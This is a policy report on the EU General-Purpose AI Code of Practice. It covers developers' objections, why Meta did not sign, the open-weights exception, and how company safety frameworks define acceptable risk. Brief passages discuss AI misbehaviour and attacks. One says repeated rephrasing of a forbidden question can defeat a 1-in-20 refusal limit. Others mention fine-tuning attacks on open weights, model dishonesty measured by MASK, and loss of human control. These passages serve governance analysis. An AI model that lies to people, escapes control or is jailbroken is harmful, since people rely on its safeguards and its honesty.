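The Frontier Model Forum told NIST that "the science and metrology of frontier AI safety is still relatively immature" (metrology is the science of measurement) and concluded that best practice should change as knowledge improves. SIIA, an American software trade body, wanted NIST to go further and label practices "aspirational" wherever it could not offer technical guidance on carrying them out.

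Microsoft used the same premise to argue against a duty to obtain outside assessments. In the April paper, it called the science and standards of AI evaluation "nascent". It said that few outside experts could assess systemic risks in a model and that criteria for trusting their tests were still in development. It proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment only if a model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. A developer with a strong evaluation team would never meet the second condition, and such developers build most of the models that people worry about.

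Microsoft is right about the shortage of assessors, and a poor outside assessment could give false reassurance. But if the science is immature, the company's own tests are unreliable too, so it has less reason to trust its conclusion that a risk is acceptable. That makes a second team with different methods and no stake in the release more valuable. The shortage would also be less severe if the Code applied to only 5 to 15 companies, as its drafters expected.

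Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI gave the fullest answer to the argument from immaturity in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Like the Forum, they were commenting on NIST's first draft. They agreed that developers should not decide whether to release a model by comparing estimated risk with a numerical limit. Instead, they wanted developers to use thresholds more broadly, including capability thresholds, validate their tests and estimates, and write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. On this view, developers still have a duty when risk measurement is immature, but it takes a different form because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

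They also wanted to limit the burden on developers, with heavier duties for the most capable models and lighter versions for the rest. They estimated that at least 180 public models might meet the size and training criteria in NIST's definition, and few if any of these seemed to them to pose serious risks at the time. Companies that complain of immature science often also ask for proportionate rules, and this proposal would meet both concerns without making the practices optional for frontier companies.

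Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) made a more radical version of the argument. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, approved of much of the third draft, including the criteria for accepting risk. But it objected that only cyber offence, of the four risks every signatory had to assess, was concrete enough to measure. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current models, and called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It argued that a small developer cannot prove it took proper care over a risk if scientists have not agreed on how to test for it. It proposed moving the other three risks to the optional list until the Code's next review, in about two years.

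Hugging Face's view of biological risk was soon outdated. It had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards that year because they could not rule the danger out. Hugging Face's concern about small developers is harder to dismiss. But the final Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, which a company can carry out before there is a scientific consensus, and a developer whose model falls well short of frontier capability should have little trouble showing that.

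Some civil society groups were also sceptical of the emphasis on catastrophe. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the drafters that they were neglecting proven harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". In its 2024 submission, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, asked the AI Office to separate actual from speculative risk. CDT's point about neglected harms is sound, but it is a reason to add duties on discrimination or surveillance rather than to stop assessing catastrophic risks. A risk of unclear likelihood is not necessarily unlikely, and even a small chance of a sufficiently severe harm would justify assessment.

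### Locking in old methods

Microsoft's best example of a rule that might freeze current practice was the second draft's requirement that companies spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment. Under that rule, a company would gain nothing from a tool that does the same work faster. Microsoft said companies could automate red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It made a similar argument against requiring evaluators to hold particular degrees. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, likewise asked NIST for recommendations that "can be flexibly implemented" across different kinds of model.

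The drafters mostly accepted the premise, having already declined to prescribe a fixed set of safeguards for much the same reason. The disagreement was over what should replace prescribed methods.

For security, Microsoft proposed deferring to existing standards, such as ISO 27001 and NIST's catalogue of security controls. Standards bodies wrote these for ordinary computer systems and can take years to revise them. The standards are good places to start, but referring to them would also lock in particular practices, in documents that the AI Office does not control.

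An outcome-oriented rule for model safety requires someone to measure the outcome. Microsoft argued both that the Code should base its requirements on results and that the science of evaluation was too young to support a requirement for outside testing. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can yet measure reliably whether a safeguard has made a model safe, a regulator that stops checking methods has little left to check. Outcome-oriented rules work better for security, where a company can hire attackers to try to steal its model weights and count how often they succeed.

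Outcome-oriented rules also raise the question of who defines the outcome. Hugging Face pointed out that the third draft left the meaning of "harmful" and "manipulation" to developers, whose commercial interests might conflict with public health. Bryson (2025), a researcher on AI governance, complained in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* that the chapter spent "too much time telling companies to navel gaze". She wanted every organisation producing AI products to "monitor and be monitored" for systemic risk. Her objection applies more strongly to the final Code, under which companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

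Of the third draft's demands, the one for state-of-the-art safeguards is the least likely to lock in old practice, because the standard rises as methods improve. The lock-in argument supports removing the engineering-hours quota and may support removing detailed security controls, but it gives no reason to replace "state-of-the-art" safeguards with "appropriate" ones.

### Paperwork and safety staff

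In the February paper, Microsoft said that reporting every six months would divert safety engineers and researchers into "producing redundant documentation". It wanted companies to update their reports only when a model's risk profile changed significantly. The April paper added an objection to Measure II.9.2, which would require companies to submit forecasts of a model's capabilities and plans for managing its risks within four weeks of notifying the AI Office. Microsoft said that in most cases training would not be finished by then, and the result would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading".

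Trade bodies also complained about the reporting burden. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft of the Code of Practice an improvement but said its reporting duties were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the German industry federation BDI, described "highly demanding and costly reporting and compliance burdens". BDI was especially concerned about industrial uses of AI, which the safety chapter would hardly affect.

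Reporting takes up the time of scarce safety specialists, but Microsoft did not estimate how many hours a report takes or what share duplicates other work. Hugging Face, which doubted that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, was more precise about where duplication occurred. It credited the third draft with avoiding repeated assessments of models derived from one another. Sharing assessments across such models saves staff time without depriving the regulator of information.

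Replacing periodic reports with reports after a "major shift" would leave the company to decide when a shift had occurred. That is a weakness when risk rises gradually, for instance as attackers learn more ways around a filter, because a fixed reporting date would require the company to check for such changes.

Microsoft's case against the four-week forecast is stronger, because a company knows much less about a model before its training and testing are complete. But even a wrong forecast can be useful, because a plan written before the results arrive gives the regulator something to compare them with. This guards against the judgements in hindsight that Koessler and colleagues warned about. The drafters could have achieved this by asking for a page or two on expected capabilities and planned safeguards, instead of the detailed submission that Microsoft objected to.

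Asking for fewer reports is also in tension with asking for freedom over methods, because flexible rules tend to need more documentation, at least from companies that use the flexibility. If every company uses the same security controls, an inspector can check for them with a list, but a company that chooses its own has to explain its choice, as the final Code requires when a company substitutes a different control.

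The Frontier Model Forum objected to disclosure more because of the danger than because of the staff time involved. It warned NIST that publishing the details of evaluations could help attackers get around protections. Test questions could also end up in a later model's training data, making the test useless. It suggested publishing some prompts and keeping others hidden. Schuett and colleagues recommended that companies report certain information directly to the government, so that regulators could see sensitive material without making it public. Hugging Face wanted more openness, and criticised the third draft for discouraging companies from sharing evaluations with other researchers. The Forum's concern is persuasive for tests involving weapons, but less so for most others.

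### Marginal risk and ALARP

These four arguments are mostly about how companies should show that they manage risk, and the submissions contain much less about how low the risk should be. The Frontier Model Forum came closest to addressing that question when it asked NIST to clarify whether its guidance amounted to a "marginal risk" approach. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it, for example with a search engine or another model. The Forum considered this the appropriate approach to major threats such as chemical and biological weapons, though it accepted that absolute risk might matter more for harms such as bias. Microsoft's first condition for outside assessment, that a model pose additional risks compared with existing models, rests on the same idea.

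The marginal approach is attractive because it counts only the risk a company adds. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 6,000 without a new model and 1 in 5,000 with it. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the total chance would be exceeded even without the model, but the model adds only 1 in 30,000, well within the same limit on marginal risk. If five companies each release a model that adds that much, however, the total chance doubles to 1 in 3,000 without any company exceeding its limit. The result is worse if companies keep updating the starting point to include their rivals' models.

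No developer submission found for this report addresses ALARP by name. Microsoft's two papers and the Forum's comment don't mention it, though the Forum was responding to guidance from the United States, where the British doctrine has no legal standing. Other submissions, including Google's 102-page paper, may discuss it.

Microsoft made an argument similar to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") when it said that some provisions in the third draft would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear added value. But ALARP presumes that the employer will adopt a measure, whereas Microsoft's argument would require the drafters to show first that the measure was worth the resources.

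## Who signed the Code and why Meta refused

Microsoft signed the final Code although the drafters had turned down several of its requests. Most of the other large Western developers signed too, in the weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none.

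### The signatories

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to a note on the page, xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter and will have to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta was not on the list, nor were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

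The number of signatures is a poor measure of support for the safety rules. Many of the 21 signatories, such as Fastweb and ServiceNow, are not generally considered frontier developers, and the safety chapter matters only to providers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that neither builds nor plans to build such a model may still sign that chapter, and then names the models it will apply the chapter to.

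The list has also shrunk. It began with 26 companies on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Accexible, a small firm, was still on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but had gone by September. None of the large developers has left. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Commission's page does not explain why names have disappeared.

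### What the signatories said

By its own later account, OpenAI was the first American company to sign. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI set one condition, that the AI Board, which represents the member states, formally approve the text. The Commission and the Board have since confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. OpenAI said that signing "reinforces" safety measures it already had, and listed its safety framework and the reports it publishes with major models. Its reservation was about European start-ups, for which it wanted compliance to be "as simple and streamlined as possible". Much of the post is about data centres, schools and OpenAI's plans to expand in Europe.

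Anthropic said the Code advanced "transparency, safety and accountability", and that the frameworks it requires build on Anthropic's own policy. Of the five, only Anthropic raised the methods of risk assessment. It said developers were "still developing best practices" for assessing the risks the Code names, so the rules should remain flexible. As an example of useful flexibility, it cited a recent change to its own policy that clarified which attackers one of its security standards covers. The Code is less flexible on that point, because a signatory's security goal must cover both insiders and non-state attackers from outside.

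Google was more openly reluctant. It said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow AI development and deployment in Europe. Its examples were "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals, and the exposure of trade secrets. The trade secrets concern could apply to the safety chapter, which requires signatories to send the AI Office detailed reports on their models, but Google did not name a clause.

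Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on 18 July that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). On 31 July, Microsoft confirmed that it would sign. Nanna-Louise Linde, who runs its European government affairs, said the company wanted to build trust in its models and demonstrate its compliance with EU law. She also called the Act "a complex regulation that would benefit from simplification" (CIO Dive, 2025). She did not repeat the objections to outside assessment and six-monthly reports that Microsoft had sent to Berlin.

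xAI announced its partial signature the same day. It said it supported AI safety, but called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Of the five, xAI was the harshest critic of the EU's rules, yet the chapter it accepted is the one that forbids a company to proceed unless it judges the risk acceptable.

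None of the five mentioned that rule or the standard of "appropriate" safeguards. Their silence may mean they were content, which would be unsurprising because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both said, in effect, that the Code asked for things they were already doing.

Signatories also had some leeway at first. The AI Office said it would not necessarily treat a signatory as in breach if it had not yet carried out every commitment, and gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that takes time. Signing does not bind a company to future versions either. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text, so each company could decline if the Office restored the duty to reduce risk beyond an acceptable level. The signatures are therefore good evidence that these developers accept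 a rule that lets them set their own limit, but weak evidence that they would accept a stricter one.

### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that Meta would not sign it. TheFly, a financial news service, reproduced the post at length. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," Kaplan wrote. He said that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and that this over-reach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe. He also endorsed a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Bosch and SAP, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on implementation.

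Kaplan's post does not say which measures went too far or what was uncertain, and it does not mention acceptable risk, safeguards, copyright or model weights. The same day, the Commission published further guidance on the rules for general-purpose models (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). That guidance may have settled some of the uncertainties, but Kaplan's complaint is too general to check.

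Any link between Meta's refusal and the Code's rules on risk is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one to consider. Microsoft had also complained that the Code exceeded the Act, mostly with the safety chapter in mind, and that chapter is the Code's longest. But Meta had already attacked the Code in February 2025, when the second draft was current. By July, the drafters had dropped the duty to reduce risk further and the demand for state-of-the-art safeguards, and Meta still refused, so those two demands, at least, do not seem to have been decisive.

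Copyright is a second possible reason for Meta's refusal. According to the law firm BCLP, the Code expects signatories to respect notices by which rights holders reserve their works, to limit infringing outputs by technical means, and to give rights holders a way to complain. Google and xAI both objected specifically to the copyright provisions. Meta could have had the same concern, but if that had been its only objection, it could have signed just the safety chapter, as xAI did. It could also have signed the other two chapters if only the safety rules had troubled it. Meta's decision to sign nothing suggests that it objected to more than one chapter, or to the Code as a whole.

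Meta's leadership made only one specific complaint, which was about open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (Stieffatre, 2025) reports that Kaplan, at a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it added "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". The complaint applies to the final text as well as the drafts. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them if it later finds the risk unacceptable, and it cannot prevent the fine-tuning attacks that the Code expects safeguards to withstand. So an objection on behalf of open models could also be an objection to the safeguard rules, though Kaplan never put it that way.

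Mistral's signature counts against this explanation, since Mistral also publishes the weights of large models. However, Mistral may have thought that its models were too far from the frontier for the Code's strictest rules on safeguards to matter.

Politics alone could explain the refusal, without an objection to any particular clause. Most of Kaplan's post is about Europe's direction and competitiveness, and the businesses he cited wanted a delay in the Act, not a narrower Code. The American government was also hostile. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic faced the same politics and signed.

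On the evidence from 2025, open weights is the best-supported specific reason for Meta's refusal, because Kaplan gave it himself. A general dislike of the EU's approach probably played a part too. The case that Meta refused because of the rule on acceptable risk is much weaker.

### What refusal changes

The AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks and notify the Commission of the model. Signing affects how the provider proves compliance.

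The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A company that has not signed must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with those in the Code as one way to do this. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout the models' lives. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

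If Meta follows the Commission's suggestion, it will have to compare its practices with the Code, which it called an over-reach. The Code's commitments would not bind it, and it could argue that another way of judging risk meets the Act equally well. But it would have to argue this clause by clause to the AI Office, which already regards the Code as adequate.

xAI is in the same position for two chapters. It can point to the Code on safety and security, but has to find its own way to show that it meets the duties on copyright and transparency.

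Refusing had few consequences for Meta in 2025. The European Commission could not enforce the rules for any general-purpose model until August 2026, and it says models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama 4, Meta's main model at the time of the refusal, fell under the longer deadline, but any new model Meta has since brought to the EU market does not.

### Why an open licence does not remove the duties

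The AI Act makes an exception for open models, but it may not help Meta. Article 53(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, applies to providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. They need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research use, or that require large companies to get separate permission once they have more than a certain number of users.

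The exception is narrow even for a small model. An open developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because publishing weights does not necessarily reveal what data the developer trained the model on or whether it respected copyright, as Recital 104 of the Act explains (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train a model. According to the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, neither the model's transparency nor its open licence is then sufficient reason to excuse the provider.

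The rule makes sense given the purpose of the exception. Documentation helps other people understand a model, and open publication can do much the same, so requiring both would be partly redundant. But publication does nothing to assess or mitigate the danger that someone will use the model to attack a power grid, and it makes some safeguards easier to remove. It does let outside researchers study the model and find its faults sooner. Openness should therefore count in a developer's favour when it assesses the risk, but the developer should still have to do the assessment.

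*Meta Refuses to Sign EU's Voluntary AI Safety Guidelines*, a news article from the time of the refusal, put Llama 4 above the threshold, though this was not an official finding. If the article was right, Meta would have had to report Llama 4's risks to the AI Office by 2027, regardless of how open its licence was.

### Meta's position since the refusal

In July 2026, Meta signed a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. It covers Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to mark synthetic content as artificial and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. This code has similar legal weight to the general-purpose Code, according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*.

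Markus Reinisch, who runs Meta's public policy in Europe, explained the decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. He wrote that Meta had been labelling AI-generated content since February 2024. He warned against a "growing array" of labels that would overwhelm people, and against more regulatory complexity for providers. Google and Microsoft expressed similar reservations when they signed the general-purpose Code a year earlier.

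Meta has also accepted voluntary supervision in Britain, outside the EU. When it launched its Muse assistant there in November 2026, it agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The scheme concerns personal data, not systemic risk.

These agreements make it less likely that Meta refused to sign the general-purpose Code because it opposed voluntary rules in general. They are only modest evidence, since neither required Meta to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, and Meta was already doing much of what the labelling agreement required.

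Meta released the first Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. In August it published the weights of a smaller version, Muse Glimmer, under a standard open-source licence. In September it had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). In October it released Muse Wonder, which Meta said matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, though it published no benchmarks.

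Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote that Meta's obligations for Muse Wonder under the AI Act would depend on whether its weights are open or closed. As she had explained a month earlier in her article on Muse Spark 1.3, this is true only for a model without systemic risk. A model that matches the best from OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly exceeds the training-compute threshold for systemic risk, so Meta would have the full set of obligations for any version it offers in the EU.

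By 21 October, Meta had in any case indicated that it wanted to keep Muse Wonder closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta instead released the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open. The exception could cover Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer if neither carries systemic risk and Meta meets the other conditions. Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, is more likely to qualify than Muse Spark Open, which Meta built for programming and for agents that carry out tasks on their own.

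Meta still had not signed the general-purpose Code. The problems it foresaw for open models no longer fully explain this, because most of them don't apply to its closed flagship, Muse Wonder. Meta can add filters to that model, restrict who uses it, or withdraw it. Meta may want to keep the option of opening a frontier model later, or it may object to parts of the Code unrelated to model weights. It may also have concluded that, after a year of preparing to comply by other means, signing would gain it little. Kaplan's statement fits all of these explanations equally well.

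## What the companies' safety frameworks say about acceptable risk

Under the Code, each signatory writes its own test of acceptable risk. Most of the large developers had some kind of test in their safety frameworks before they signed. These frameworks follow an idea introduced in 2023 by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks that all aim to keep risk at an acceptable level. In a footnote to an earlier edition, METR (2025) wrote that there was no consensus on what counts as acceptable.

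### The wording in each framework

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Up to and including version 2.2, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which gives more weight to what rival developers do. The policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May.

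OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Minimize" suggests reducing risk as far as possible, but "sufficiently" removes most of that meaning. The framework also refers to safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" risks and to keeping residual risks "at acceptable levels", apparently with the same meaning. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but does not appear to have published it by the start of December.

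Google DeepMind uses the plainest wording. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) allows a dangerous model to go ahead if the company judges that safeguards have brought the residual risk "to an acceptable level".

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 promised processes to keep risks "within acceptable levels", as reproduced in *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a page on the company policy tracker ConductAtlas. Version 1.1 sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. On 8 April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The new framework still sets thresholds by outcome, but it may not have kept the three risk levels unchanged.

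xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is the only one of the seven that states its acceptance test in numbers. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and its dishonesty rate must be under 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it believes when a prompt pressures it to lie.

Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft will release a model if its safeguards bring the risk down to "low" or "medium" and the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Amazon commits not to deploy a model that exceeds its capability thresholds unless it has "appropriate" safeguards, a word the Code's drafters later chose too.

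| Framework | Who decides | Test for release | Further reduction required after passing | State-of-the-art safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards meet the standard for the capability threshold reached | No | No |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No, though OpenAI expects to improve safeguards | No; security draws on industry best practice |
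| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Internal governance bodies | No capability level reached, or residual risk "acceptable" | No | No; safeguards must be proportionate |
| Meta, version 1.1 (2025, since replaced) | A leadership team | Risk "moderate" after safeguards | No | No |
| xAI (August 2025) | xAI, with a staff owner for each risk | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; dishonesty under 1 in 2 on MASK | No | No |
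| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executive officers or their delegates | Risk "low" or "medium" after safeguards, and outweighed by benefits | No | No |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Senior leadership | "Appropriate" safeguards above a capability threshold | No | No |

### Who decides

In all seven frameworks, the company that built the model decides whether its risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes the process in the most detail. Its Safety Advisory Group, drawn from the company's own leaders, reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends whether to release it. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

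The advisers have little independence from the person they advise. Company leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but need not. The arrangement's merits are that it makes one identifiable person responsible for accepting the risk, requires a record of the group's reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the test results and recommendations. Its main weakness is that the same person is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

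Google DeepMind added a governance section in version 3.1 of its framework. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the update an improvement overall but the governance section thin, and concluded that the framework still relied on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". Google DeepMind also lets an "appropriate governance function" skip the capability assessment for low-risk external releases, such as to a few trusted testers, if it finds the residual risk acceptable.

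### How the tests work

All seven companies start from the model's capabilities, as Koessler and colleagues recommended. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it can give meaningful help to novices trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or complete the work without human intervention. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

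OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date avoids a problem with marginal risk, where each new model can look harmless compared with the last one. But OpenAI uses this baseline only to decide whether a model is dangerous. When deciding whether the safeguards are good enough, it also considers rival models already on the market.

To choose safeguards, staff list plausible ways a model could cause the harm, then pick measures against each. For each safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold". The framework gives examples of measurements, such as how much effort testers need to get past a refusal or how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered jailbreak, but no values for any of them. Any numerical limits OpenAI has are in internal reports, and the advisory group still makes an overall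 judgement.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a set of stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer and better structured, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no "level of assurance", so the document was not much of a commitment. The review seems closer to the truth. Requiring a threshold for each safeguard is better than requiring none, but the process doesn't prevent OpenAI from setting it after learning what the safeguard can do.

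If a model reaches none of the capability levels in Google DeepMind's framework, the company deems its risk acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities needed for severe harm. If a model does reach a misuse level, the company decides whether the residual risk is acceptable by weighing how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how frequent and severe related incidents have been. These factors are sensible, but the framework doesn't specify how much weight each should get or what result would count as a failure.

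The second route is also narrower than the Code's rule, which covers development and use as well as sale. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires an acceptable result on deployment safeguards only before external release. It can keep developing the model and using it internally without that result, as long as the weights are secure enough. A model that reaches a critical level for automating AI research needs the safeguards for high-risk internal uses too.

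The security requirement also has exceptions. The framework recommends a security level for each capability level, but the company can accept a lower level it considers adequate, for instance because rivals protect similar models no better. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without the weighting towards safety that British law requires under ALARP.

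Meta's version 1.1 came closest to defining acceptable risk. A model was critical risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had described, and Meta would stop developing it. A model was high risk if it gave significant help but not enough to carry out the scenario. Meta could release it only after safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, the level at which a model gave no significant help. Outsiders could at least dispute how Meta classified a model, though they would mostly be arguing about what counted as "significant".

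xAI's limits look stricter than they are. Suppose that the 1-in-20 rate applied independently to every attempt. Someone who rephrased a forbidden question ten times would then have a 40 per cent chance of getting an answer, and after 45 attempts the chance would be 90 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is not far from the success rate that Bengio and colleagues reported for sophisticated attackers. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some questions every time and answer others every time. Without knowing which questions fall into the 1 in 20, nobody can tell whether the limit is safe. A model that gives away the hardest step in making a pathogen once in a hundred requests passes, while one that answers 6 per cent of fairly harmless questions fails.

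The MASK limit is even harder to connect to a harm. Under it, xAI would accept a model that lied in 49 per cent of the cases designed to test its honesty. The test puts pressure on models to lie, so such a model would not necessarily lie in half its ordinary conversations. MASK may be a reasonable indicator of whether people can trust a model's account of itself, which is relevant to loss of control, but it does not measure whether a model can escape human control or how likely it is to try.

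### What happens after a model passes

None of the seven frameworks requires a developer to reduce risk further before releasing a model that already meets the framework's standard. Google DeepMind's is the most explicit, limiting its safeguards to those "required to bring a model to an acceptable level of risk", although it adds that other considerations may lead the company to apply stricter ones. It also calls for safeguards proportionate to the risk's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation", a principle that can also justify omitting a safeguard.

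OpenAI comes closest to accepting a duty to keep reducing risk when it writes, "We expect to continuously improve our safeguards over time." This is a forecast, and OpenAI attaches no consequence to falling short of it. The company commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but this only restores the earlier level of safety. Google DeepMind reassesses a model when a new version is more capable in a way that could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, which has the same effect.

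In the example of the extra filter, OpenAI would therefore need the filter only if its leadership was not satisfied with the existing safeguards, regardless of the filter's price or the fact that it halved the risk. Microsoft would also ask whether the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk, but a very useful model could pass that test without the filter.

The frameworks are no clearer about state-of-the-art safeguards than about acceptable risk. OpenAI's security controls combine "industry best practices" with its own innovations and align with standards such as ISO 27001, but a company can follow best practices and still fall well short of the best protection available. Anthropic gave more detail in October 2024, describing four layers of planned safeguards: access controls, filters that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring for missed threats, and rapid fixes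 for new jailbreaks. It expected to update the filters regularly to cover newly discovered attacks. But Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, so the policy itself required only that its safeguards meet the relevant standard.

OpenAI applies something like a state-of-the-art rule to its tests rather than its safeguards. It measures a model's dangerous capabilities with "the best presently-available scaffolds", meaning the tools and software that help a model perform at its best. The final Code makes the same division between tests and safeguards. OpenAI published its version three months before the Code, so it is plausible that the drafters settled on a demand that at least one large developer already met, though this does not show that OpenAI influenced them.

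### Why outsiders cannot check "acceptable"

A statement that a risk is acceptable means little unless it specifies the harm, how likely that harm is allowed to be, and over what period. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no probability.

Suppose one company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage, and another accepts only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The expected damage is $200 million a year for the first and $200,000 for the second. Both could adopt OpenAI's wording, follow its procedure and truthfully report that they had sufficiently minimised the risk. Readers of the two reports would not learn that one company accepted a thousand times more risk than the other. The first company could also relax its limit to 1 in 100 to keep up with a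 competitor without changing its published framework.

Outsiders can check parts of the procedure, such as whether a company published test results and whether the safeguards it listed exist, and precise rules make this easier. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The breach was trivial, but anyone with the dates could have identified it. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Nobody could similarly report whether a risk stayed below an acceptable level, because the policy did not define that level.

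If a company published its risk limit as a probability, outsiders could ask how it estimated the risk, recalculate the risk with less favourable assumptions, compare the limit with those of other developers or industries, and see when the company changed it. They still could not tell from a disaster-free record whether the company was meeting its limit. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year and the true chance of a disaster were 1 in 100, the company would still have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

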